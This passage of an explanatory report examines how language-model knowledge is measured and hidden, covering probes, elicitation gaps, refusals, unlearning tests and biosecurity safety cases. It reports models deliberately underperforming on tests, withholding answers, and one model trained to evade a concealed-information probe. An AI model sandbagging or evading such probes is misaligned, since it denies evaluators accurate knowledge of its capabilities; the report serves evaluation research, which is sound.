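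The more relevant figure is how much the probe adds to the margin, which was 0.076 in AUC for the smallest model and only 0.008 for one with 8 billion parameters, about the size of those in *Inside-Out*. But the larger model's margin already had an AUC of 0.98, which left little room for improvement. On short routes through a grid, which the smallest model could only partly follow, the margin reached an AUC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70. A larger gap on obscure facts, where models also only partly succeed, would fit this pattern.

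Thinking and the first-token cues of Sok and colleagues both help models recall facts without a probe, and they might bring out many of the same answers. *Thinking to Recall*, by Gekhman and colleagues, included the same four kinds of fact as *Inside-Out*. The benefit of thinking was largest for Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the three models, and smallest for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the two studies used different models, they don't show whether thinking recovers the answers that a probe ranks first. Researchers could test this by using thinking and a probe on the same model and questions.

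### Probes on multiple-choice tests

On ordinary multiple-choice tests, probes often reveal almost no knowledge beyond what the model's own answers show. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to pick the right option from the hidden state just before a model answered. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent and the probe's gain over it in percentage points.

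| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 65.2 | +0.2 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8 | +0.2 | 74.0 | −0.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9 | +2.6 | 58.6 | +3.4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 47.8 | +2.5 | 32.6 | +4.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | +21.3 | 56.7 | +19.6 |

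Llama got 45 percent of the MMLU science and mathematics questions wrong, and the probe did hardly any better. The two chose the same option on 91 percent of the questions. When these models chose wrong, therefore, a linear probe could seldom read the right answer from their internal states. This supports using such a test to measure recognition, but it does not show whether the models might recall more facts with more thinking.

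A probe trained on TruthfulQA could learn the clues in its options, which might explain why it looks like a striking exception. Park and colleagues instead suggest that models tend to give a definite answer even when they shouldn't.

They make the same suggestion about BBQ, a test of social bias in which "undetermined" is the right answer to about half the questions. Llama chose that option for 13 to 27 percent of questions, and the probe chose it for 38 to 51 percent. The difference could be because the model's answers didn't reflect what it knew, or because the probe learned in training how often "undetermined" is right.

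### Larger models and unfamiliar questions

Gekhman and colleagues did not test models with more than 9 billion parameters because the experiment required so much computation. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied a related gap in OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The training text of these models is public, so the researchers could check how often each question's subject appeared in it.

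When the subject appeared only once, the smallest model answered 54 percent of four-option questions correctly, while a probe used to judge correctness scored 84 percent. Ye and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable. Random guessing would score 25 percent on the four-option questions, whereas the probes scored between 51 and 64 percent even on questions about events after the models' training.

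They therefore ranked 48 combinations of model, prompt and question set, once by accuracy and once by probe score. On questions based on web pages, the smallest model ranked 23rd for accuracy and 5th for probe score, the middle model 19th and 6th, and the largest 5th and 15th. This suggests that larger models express more of what a probe can read. But ranks don't measure how much the models leave unexpressed, and a large model would probably rank high for accuracy anyway.

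Probes also often fail on questions unlike those they were trained on. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that they generally do not transfer to new tasks, although transfer works better between some pairs of tasks than others. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 open models in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* and found that common probing methods were unreliable on new material and sometimes did worse than asking the model directly.

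Probes can fail on new kinds of statements even when the model is large. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.95 for probes on Llama 3.3 70B when the training and test statements were of the same kind. Some probes also transferred well to other kinds, but one trained on a particular form of lying had an AUC of 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, meaning it usually rated the false ones as more truthful. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them.

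The researchers trained and tested the *Inside-Out* probe on the same four types of question, so its success does not show that it would work on chemistry or law. A probe's failure also does not show that a model lacks the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes trained on examples that gave them no way to distinguish the true answer from the answer the model had been told to give. These probes failed when the two answers differed, but a probe trained on more varied examples recovered the truth perfectly from the same model.

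### Withheld answers and unknown ones

A model may give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one or is withholding it. Dingeto adapted a police technique, the concealed information test, to tell these cases apart. In the police version, an investigator shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto looks for the answer option that stands out in a model's hidden states.

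It starts with questions that the model is known to answer correctly. For each one, it takes the hidden state at the end of the right option and subtracts the average state of the distractors. Averaging these differences gives a direction, *w*, which serves as the probe's weights. For a new question, each option with hidden state *x* gets the score

*r* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …,

and the option with the highest score is the one the model seems to recognise. Ten known questions were enough to make this work well in one model.

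Across eight models, the method identified the right option for 70 to 87 percent of withheld answers. For questions the models did not know, it did so for 28 to 40 percent, close to the 25 percent expected by chance.

In practice, a tester doesn't know which option is right. Dingeto therefore subtracts the score of the option the model chose from the highest score. A large difference suggests that the model recognised one answer and gave another. In three models that withheld answers in different ways, this difference separated withheld from unknown answers with AUCs of 0.72, 0.89 and 0.85. A detector that used only the models' outputs reached 0.65, 0.85 and 0.86. Combining the two methods worked best for the second and third models, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.90.

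An AUC of 0.72 is useful for deciding whether a whole test looks suspicious, but not for judging a single answer. If a tester compared a random withheld answer with a random unknown one, the unknown one would look more suspicious 28 percent of the time. The task was also harder than it sounds because a question counted as known only if the original model got it right in every rotation of the options, so the "unknown" group included some questions the model could answer in certain orders.

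Dingeto also tested whether the model uses the information the method reads. Adding the direction *w* to the hidden states of a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 19 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions. This is better evidence than most probing studies offer, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use to answer.

The method needs a list of candidate answers, and the detector also needs an earlier or honest version of the model. Training can also defeat the probe. Dingeto trained one model to hide its recognition, and the readings for questions it could still answer correctly fell to the level of questions it didn't know. A high reading can reveal knowledge that a test score misses, but a low one is weak evidence of ignorance if someone may have trained the model to evade the probe.

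## Why a low score can hide knowledge

Few models have been trained to hide what they recognise. A low score more often has an ordinary cause, such as a poor prompt or a refusal to answer. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show what it can do, for example by rewording the prompt, letting the model think for longer, giving it tools or training it further.

### The elicitation gap

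The elicitation gap is the best score a model reaches under a stated set of conditions minus the score the tester reported. The example here uses invented results for a test of 200 questions with written answers. In it, fine-tuning means further training on sample questions from the same field.

| Condition | Score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Default prompt, one answer | 40 |
| Thinking, one answer | 55 |
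| Thinking, most common of 16 answers | 58 |
| Fine-tuned, thinking, one answer | 63 |
| Thinking, any of 16 answers correct | 78 |

Suppose the developer reported 40 percent. A second team that only let the model think before answering would find a gap of 15 points. Taking the most common of 16 answers would widen the gap to 18 points, and fine-tuning would widen it to 23. The bottom row would widen it to 38, but that is a different kind of score because nobody picked out the correct answers.

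Trying another condition can raise the best score but never lower it, so the true gap is at least as large as the measured one. To know the true gap, a tester would need the best result from every possible prompt, tool and training method, including those nobody has invented yet. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no obvious point at which to stop trying. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

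The lower bound holds only if the improvement is real. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 50 percent. On 200 questions, chance alone typically moves a score by about 3.5 points either way. If chance affected each prompt's score independently, the best of the 20 would average about 57 percent, and the tester would report a 7-point gap that doesn't exist. Testers can avoid this error by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

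The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that elicitation can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. This figure covers many techniques and tasks and doesn't translate into points on a particular test, but it means a score is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions that produced it. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, a claim that leaves out these conditions is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

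### When any of several answers counts

Testers often sample several answers to each question and count a success if at least one is correct. This score is called pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of samples. If each sample has an independent probability *p* of being correct, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time. With 16 samples, the correct answer will appear at least once with a probability of 99.7 percent. But a user who doesn't know the answer has to choose among the samples, and the most common one will usually be wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that more samples make this worse, because the most common answer among them becomes more likely to be the one the model is most likely to give.

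*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) tested sampled answers to 441 hard geometry problems. A single answer was correct 24.2 percent of the time on average, but at least one of 16 answers was correct for 68.9 percent of the problems. A program trained to choose among the 16 picked a correct answer for only 38.0 percent. Doubling the number of answers from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer, called pass@*k*, by almost 9 points, but raised the accuracy of the chosen answer by only 0.1 points. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@*k* minus the accuracy of the chosen answer, which is about 31 points here.

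Pass@*k* is the right measure for someone who can easily check answers, such as a programmer who can run each version of a program against a set of tests, but it overstates how useful the model is to anyone else.

Counting a question as solved if any sample is correct also rewards luck. On a four-option test, blind guessing scores 68 percent with four samples and 99 percent with 16, so the score is useless there. Written answers can have the same problem if only a few are plausible. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a small model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 samples per problem, the model solved every problem at least once. Random guessing among those 30 values would solve about 97 percent of the problems with 100 samples each.

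Dragoi and colleagues suggest reporting the share of problems that a model solves at least a given fraction of the time. On five kinds of unfamiliar mathematics problem, the same small model was right 8.3 percent of the time on average. It solved 14.9 percent in at least one of five attempts, but only 1.1 percent in at least four. Its average therefore came mostly from problems it solved only occasionally. A very strict threshold would hide knowledge again, because a model that is usually right still makes occasional mistakes.

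### Prompts, thinking and tools

The best recent figures on prompts, from *Brittlebench*, show that typos and similar flaws can lower a strong model's score by several points. They don't show the elicitation gap, which is how much a tester could raise the score by improving on an ordinary prompt.

Thinking can make a larger difference. On WikiProfile, it cut GPT-5's failures to recall stored facts by about two thirds. The benefit varies by subject. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, mentions advanced mathematics as a field where more reasoning effort can especially matter.

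Tools are different because they can supply knowledge that the model never had. The chatbots in the BBC news study scored much lower without web search. Those lower scores did not understate the chatbots' stored knowledge, but they were far below the accuracy a user would get with search on.

*Deep Ignorance* tested models whose training text left out material related to biological weapons. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The models lacked the knowledge themselves but did well when the relevant abstract came with the question. The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so this result shows only that the models could understand the abstracts. The researchers also note that a person with the model's search tool could find the abstract without the model's help.

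### Refusals as missing data

A refusal to answer doesn't show whether a model knows the answer, but many scoring programs count it as an error. The smallest Llama 2 model scored zero in one MMLU subject for this reason.

Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 four-option questions and gets 49 of the other 70 right. It scores 49 percent if refusals count as errors and 70 percent if the tester drops them. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 49 to 79 percent. Blind guesses on the 30 refused questions would have added 7.5 correct answers on average, so counting refusals as errors gives the model a lower score on those questions than random guessing would. The usual correction for guessing then lowers the score further.

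Dropping the refusals can also bias the score, because models tend to refuse the questions that sound most dangerous, and these may be harder or easier than the rest. The 70 percent covers only the questions the model answered, which in a test of dangerous knowledge are probably the less important ones. Reporting the number of refusals and the range from 49 to 79 percent at least shows how much is unknown.

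A better solution is to test a version of the model that its developer has trained not to refuse. If both versions answer the same questions, the difference between their scores estimates how much the public version's refusals concealed, although the extra training may also have changed other things. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should publish results from before and after they add safeguards, and that readers should treat even these scores as lower bounds. The earlier results matter because safeguards can fail, while the later ones are still useful because they show what an ordinary user will encounter.

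A model may also deliberately do worse on a test than it could, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes.

### Training meant to remove knowledge

Developers can try to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a finished model by training it further, which is called unlearning. They often check the result with a multiple-choice test such as WMDP, where a score near 25 percent looks like success.

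*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which unlearning lowered a model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 percent. A very small amount of further training on other material raised it to 62.4 percent. After correction for guessing, the three scores are 53, 7 and 50 percent. The model regained the answers to about 400 questions, far more than so little training could have taught it, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning even though the test had detected almost none of it.

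However, recovered answers do not always show that knowledge survived. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on questions about some invented authors, and it then did better on questions about other invented authors. It could not have known anything about the second group, because they were invented after its release. The questions must have shared patterns that helped the model guess.

A prompt might also supply answers. Feng and colleagues trained a copy of another small model until it had memorised the WMDP biology test, then used a program to find a prompt that worked well on that copy. The prompt raised the original model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They conclude that such prompts can carry answers into a model. This is plausible, but a better prompt might also have raised the score without containing any answers. A prompt found with a copy that had not been trained on the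 test would have been a useful comparison.

The score also depends on the scoring method. With one such prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9 percent on WMDP by letter scoring but 26.3 percent when the researchers marked what it wrote. The second figure suggests that the model still couldn't state most of the answers, although the first alone would suggest that the unlearning had failed.

The order of the options can also hide knowledge. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images. The researchers taught it a set of science questions with the options in several orders, so that it would learn the answers and not just their letters. They then used unlearning to remove some of the questions. Of the removed questions that the model now got wrong in the original order, it answered 25 percent correctly in every other order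 tested. For a model that had never trained on those questions, the figure was 6 percent. On a second set of questions the figures were 9 and 7 percent, so the effect doesn't always appear.

Rewording the questions can also reveal knowledge that a low score hides. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models* (2026) found that models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on differently phrased questions about the same claims. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that models could still use supposedly removed facts, often more readily on questions that combined several facts than on direct ones.

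Repeated sampling gives more ambiguous evidence. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 128 answers per question from models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. They counted a fact as leaked if at least one answer implied it. The table gives the percentage of facts leaked by versions of a 1-billion-parameter model.

| Version of the model | 1 sample | 128 samples |
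|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 28.8 | 88.6 |
| Never trained on the facts | 16.9 | 62.2 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6 | 74.5 |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 55.2 |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1 | 4.1 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing unlearning methods fail to make models forget. But a model that had never seen the facts also "leaked" 62 percent of them, presumably because many answers are easy to guess in 128 attempts. Only leakage above 62 percent is evidence that knowledge survived. NPO, a common method, leaves an excess of 12 points, while BLUR-NPO leaves none.

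RULE-GradDiff, which Reisizadeh and colleagues developed, has the opposite problem. Its score of 4 percent is far below what guessing would give, so the training seems to have taught the model to avoid the correct answers. That may be what a developer wants, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

A chance-level score can also mean that the model has stopped functioning on the topic. After unlearning with NPO, another model scored 26 percent on WMDP's biology questions. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90 percent of the time. It wrote gibberish when given no options, so those choices may not have been honest admissions of ignorance. Neither format could show how much of the knowledge remained.

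A score that stays high after unlearning is also ambiguous. *SHRED* (2026) compared WMDP's correct answers with the texts that developers try to make models forget. Only 46 percent of the cybersecurity answers shared even one long keyword with those texts, and many of the matches were coincidences. A model could forget everything in the texts and still answer many of the questions using what it learned from other sources. The overlap was 93 percent for biology, so the problem is probably smaller there.

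### Models that never saw the material

*Deep Ignorance* gives an example of low scores from models that never had the knowledge being tested. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For the strictest version, they removed the 8 to 9 percent of documents that contained suspicious keywords. They compared these filtered models with one trained on all the documents and then trained further to suppress that knowledge.

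The suppressed model scored slightly lower than the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, which made it look as if it knew less. Under option-likelihood scoring, which doesn't show the models the options, the suppressed model scored higher than the filtered models, which fell to chance.

Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text showed that the suppressed model's low scores were misleading. Its scores on the dangerous topics rose quickly, although the new text had nothing to do with them, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models' scores also stayed much lower than the suppressed model's when the researchers trained them on text about the missing subject.

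This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, and it shows that similar multiple-choice scores can have very different causes. But the models were small, and the unfiltered one got only about half of WMDP's biology questions right. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Some of the more invasive tests raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their scores with the options hidden. The researchers suspect that the models had learned general tricks for choosing among options, which would make the multiple-choice score too high.

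### What evaluators should do and report

Official guidance on elicitation is recent. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft on automated tests of language models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary. In July, NAAIMES published guidance that builds on the draft and covers elicitation in more detail.

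NAAIMES recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour on two to five questions, adjust prompts and settings on 70 to 80 percent of them, and use the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final score. This prevents the false gap in the example with 20 prompts, but it makes the final score less precise. A test of 200 questions would leave about 50 for the final score, and a result near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 14 points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in each group matters more.

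Evaluators should also try each question several times, but this is a poor substitute for more questions. If the results of two attempts at the same question have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* attempts per question contain as much information about the model's accuracy as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, as Bay and Yearick show. With a correlation of 0.1, 16 attempts are worth 6.4, and no number of attempts is worth more than 10.

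NAAIMES also tells evaluators to read transcripts, especially of failures, because an average score doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a refusal, a formatting error or a misunderstood instruction. Alongside the score, they should record:

- every setting they tried, what they changed and why, and how it affected the results
- the amount of reasoning effort
- whether the model's safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them
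- the number of attempts per question and how they combined the results
- the company that ran the model, since the same model can perform differently on different services

AISI has similar rules for its own researchers, who must start from a suitable baseline and report failed attempts as well as successful ones.

This leaves open how hard an evaluator should try. Google DeepMind's researchers propose matching the effort of a motivated bad actor, and AISI also uses elicitation experiments to estimate what people with different skills and resources could get from a model. Those resources are hard to specify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that promises fine-tuning, better prompts and useful tools, with effort scaled to the resources of the relevant attackers. The assessors gave the developer 75 percent on this point because it did not say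 what resources it assumed attackers would have or how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning.

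## What test scores can support in a safety case

Suppose that a model scores 25 percent on a test of dangerous biology, and its developer concludes that it could not help anyone make a weapon. This is an inability argument. Getting from the score to the conclusion takes four premises:

1. Coverage: the test covers the knowledge that the harmful task requires.
2. Elicitation: the testers got as much out of the model as a determined attacker could.
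3. Threshold: the score is below a stated level, such as 30 percent.
4. Link: a model that scores below that level can't give anyone enough help to carry out the task.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. A reviewer who was 90 percent sure of each one, with independent doubts, would be only 66 percent sure of all four together.

### How measurement faults weaken the premises

The coverage premise fails if the questions cover the wrong things. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) say that many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. They also discuss a test in which models have to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. An attacker could use the original protocol, so it is unclear what a low score would rule out.

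The elicitation premise fails whenever the model could have done better, for example because it refused to answer or had too little time to think.

A model can score below the threshold by luck. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 32 percent would score below 30 percent about three times in ten. Clues in the options can have the opposite effect, lifting a model that lacks the knowledge above the threshold. Its developer then can't make the argument, even though the conclusion is true.

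The link premise is the hardest to support because ordinary tests provide no evidence for it. People may fail with a model that scores well, and they may succeed with one that scores badly because they can look up what it doesn't know, check its suggestions and ask again. Evidence has to come from studies of people working with a model, or from tests in which a model carries out a whole task.

### Needless caution and false reassurance

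If a score is too high, the developer needlessly restricts a model that could not have done any harm, and biologists with legitimate questions get refusals. A score that is too low falsely reassures the developer, who may then release a dangerous model without safeguards.

The two errors also make different results less reliable. The table shows an invented example with 200 models, half of which have some dangerous knowledge. All figures are percentages.

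| Test | Knowledgeable models that score low | Ignorant models that score low | Low scorers that have the knowledge | High scorers that have the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound test | 5 | 80 | 6 | 83 |
| Clues in the options | 5 | 50 | 9 | 66 |
| Poor elicitation | 40 | 80 | 33 | 75 |

On the sound test, 5 of the 100 knowledgeable models and 80 of the 100 ignorant ones score low, so only 5 of the 85 low scorers (6 percent) have the knowledge. Clues in the options let more ignorant models score high, which makes a high score less informative but hardly affects the meaning of a low one. Poor elicitation makes a low score much less informative, because a third of the low scorers then have the knowledge.

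Multiple-choice tests suit inability arguments better than most other uses. Their best-known fault is that the options help the model, and a model that fails when the right answer is listed will usually fail when it isn't. There are exceptions, such as the suppressed model in *Deep Ignorance*, which seemed to know less than the filtered models only when the options were shown.

Ho and Berg also call poor performance on biology benchmarks a good sign that a model adds little risk, and good performance "highly ambiguous". They are right about high scores, but a low score is a good sign only if the testers have ruled out the test format and weak elicitation as causes. To do that, they need to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, use more than one format, and check whether a little further training brings the score back up. The tests of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* come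 closest to meeting this standard.

Developers also have a motive to accept low scores. Ho and Berg point out that a company has to slow down and add safeguards if it finds a dangerous capability, so it has an incentive to test too little. They suggest that outside evaluators may therefore deserve more trust.

### Selecting every correct statement

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known attempt to make a biology test harder to pass without the relevant knowledge. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, published it in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says that exam-style multiple-choice questions miss a major part of laboratory work, which is working out why an experiment has failed. The VCT's questions are about such problems, and many include images.

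Each question comes with several statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others to get any credit. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the second version of the test, VCT-v2, has four to ten statements per question.

If a model judges each of five statements correctly 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets the whole question right is

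0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59.

The next table gives the expected score, in percent, for other levels of accuracy and other numbers of statements.

| Accuracy on each statement | 4 statements | 5 statements | 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (blind guessing) | 6 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 41 | 33 | 11 |
| 90 | 66 | 59 | 35 |
| 95 | 81 | 77 | 60 |

Blind guessing scores close to zero, so the usual correction for guessing makes little difference. Picking the odd one out also helps less, because the question doesn't reveal how many statements are correct.

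The errors are probably not independent, since all five statements concern the same experiment. A model that is 90 percent accurate on each statement would score 90 percent if it made all its mistakes on the same questions, and 50 percent if it never made two mistakes on one question. The figure of 59 percent, which assumes independent errors, lies between these extremes.

This format reduces the risk of needless caution but increases the risk of false reassurance. A model that judges 80 percent of statements correctly would score only about 33 percent on five-statement questions, but someone who asked it about one statement at a time would get the right answer four times out of five. A developer who sets a threshold for a test like this should therefore also report the accuracy on single statements.

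An evaluation can also omit parts of the test. The Beam developers used only the 107 text-only questions in VCT-v2 and left out the 172 that require images. That is a sensible way to compare models on text, but a low score on the text questions would be no evidence about whether a model could interpret a photograph of a failed experiment.

### Experts as a yardstick

A score of 40 percent on such a test means little by itself, so evaluators compare it with the scores of human experts. In the original study, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent, and *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that it did better than 94 percent of the experts when given the same questions.

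The scores have risen since then. An early version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent when SecureBio assessed it in April 2026, beating every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) gives a score of about 61 percent for OpenAI's latest flagship model, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6 percent.

The gap looks smaller when measured per statement. If every question had five independent statements, an expert score of 22 percent would correspond to judging about 74 percent of statements correctly, and the model's 61 percent to about 91 percent. The model would still do much better, but the experts would know far more than their score suggests.

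GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the original VCT and on VCT-v2, which SecureBio describes as more resistant to shortcuts. This suggests that shortcuts did not contribute much to its original score. The evidence would be stronger if both versions contained the same questions, because easier questions in VCT-v2 could have offset a drop in score from reduced use of shortcuts.

Expert baselines help interpret a score, but they don't establish the link between the score and the harm. A model with less knowledge than a virology professor may still have far more than its user. Someone who needs help with one step doesn't need a model that beats experts on average. A threshold at the expert level could therefore be too high for an inability argument, and only evidence about users can show where it should be.

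Thresholds can also be unclear. Ho and Berg discuss a trial in which Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 improved people's written plans. Anthropic expressed its threshold as a multiple of the score people reached with the internet alone. That score was 25 percent, so a fivefold improvement would be 125 percent, and Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100. Readers therefore could not tell how close the result was to the threshold.

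Refusals make comparisons between models harder. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its main scores, which it calls refusal-corrected. In its April assessment, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7 percent on a related test of work with human pathogens. The older Claude Opus 4 scored higher, but its score covers less than a tenth of the questions because it refused the rest.

SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task but then gave part of the solution, so its raw accuracy on some tasks was higher than the share of tasks it had agreed to do. Dropping every response that contains a refusal from the score would hide this help.

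A model can start refusing more or fewer requests without any change in what it knows. On one multi-step task, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8 percent, while all versions with the public safeguards refused every request. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which follows models after release, reports that the share of harmless biology prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent in early November. A test that counted refusals as errors could have recorded this as a large gain in knowledge.

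### The same questions with and without options

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested how seven leading models chose software for 61 biology tasks. Each model did the same tasks in two formats. In one, it picked a program from a list of 53 names, and in the other, it had to name a suitable program itself. All the models could search the web.

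Thirty-two of the questions described a function without giving a purpose. Six of the seven models got more than 80 percent of these right with the options, and all seven scored slightly higher than they did without them. The gap is much smaller than the 20 points or more that Chandak and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond.

The format probably made little difference for several reasons. Guessing among 53 names earns about 2 percent if only one is right, though some questions had several right answers. Web search helps a model find a name that it can't recall. The markers also accepted any suitable program in the written format, even if it was not on the list. The result therefore shows that the format can matter little when the list is long and the model can look things up, but not that options seldom matter. With 32 questions, a difference of 3 points is only one question.

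The other 29 questions set the choice within a specific project, with details such as the organism and the goal. All the models did worse on these, including the ones that rarely refused. Lee and colleagues warn against concluding that models know what each program does but struggle to apply that knowledge, because they wrote the project questions separately instead of adding detail to the simpler ones. The project questions may therefore have been harder in other ways. Adding a project to each of the original 32 questions would show whether the project details lower scores.

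Most of the commercial models refused many of the project questions. Lee and colleagues call this a brittle defence, because a user could leave out the context that prompted the refusal. In a safety case, such refusals belong in an argument about safeguards and are not evidence that the models are unable to answer.

The researchers also had the models operate two of the programs, with ten attempts at each version of the task. Most models that agreed to try could do it, but not every time. Their failures were often caused by a single mistake that a careful person working with the model might have caught. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which the researchers had expected to be among the most capable, declined all ten attempts at some versions, so a table of successes would list them at zero for those versions.

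### From answers to laboratory work

Experiments with people are needed to show whether a high score means that a model can guide practical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), gave beginners eight sets of biology questions. Those who could use a language model were about four times as accurate as those who could not, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. But they did worse than the models alone, so they did not make full use of the models' knowledge even on written questions.

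The results in laboratories are much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 beginners attempt a series of laboratory tasks and gave a randomly chosen group access to language models. Those with models did an estimated 1.42 times as well, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about a quarter to more than a doubling. A ten-person trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues was also inconclusive.

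One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skills that nobody can learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues tested this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) by reading the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. By the time of that experiment, o3 had outscored nearly all the experts on the VCT. High scores on questions about laboratory problems therefore did not guarantee good advice to beginners who faced such problems.

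This finding also limits how long a reassuring result stays valid. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the advice had become more accurate by 2026, which would have made little difference if manual skill had been the only obstacle. A safety case that used the 2025 trial to support its link premise would be relying on errors that newer models may not make.

Sometimes models do better in practice than in tests. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had models carry out three computer-based tasks, such as writing a program for a laboratory robot to perform a routine procedure. Eight models beat the median human expert on all three tasks, though only 9 to 13 experts attempted each one. The researchers then ran programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini on a real robot, and the procedure worked in all three attempts.

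That success rate was higher than the models' rate in the simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because, in the laboratory, a person ran each program and passed any error messages back to the model, which then corrected its mistakes. In the simulation, the model had to check its own work and often didn't. Anyone who based an inability argument on the simulated score would have underestimated what a person and the model could do together.

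Researchers still have no agreed way to convert a score into an amount of risk. SecureBio called this an open question in its review of 2025. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far current tests are from estimating real-world risk.

### What developers rely on now

In June 2025, Ho and Berg counted the biological-risk evaluations that developers had published with their most recent models. Question-and-answer tests that a program could mark made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found no information about such evaluations released by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

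Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Models scored close to the maximum on most of the public tests, but those tests left out much of what makes the real work difficult, including manual skill and access to equipment. Descriptions of the other evaluations were often too vague to interpret. Ho and Berg still thought the risk was plausible and that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

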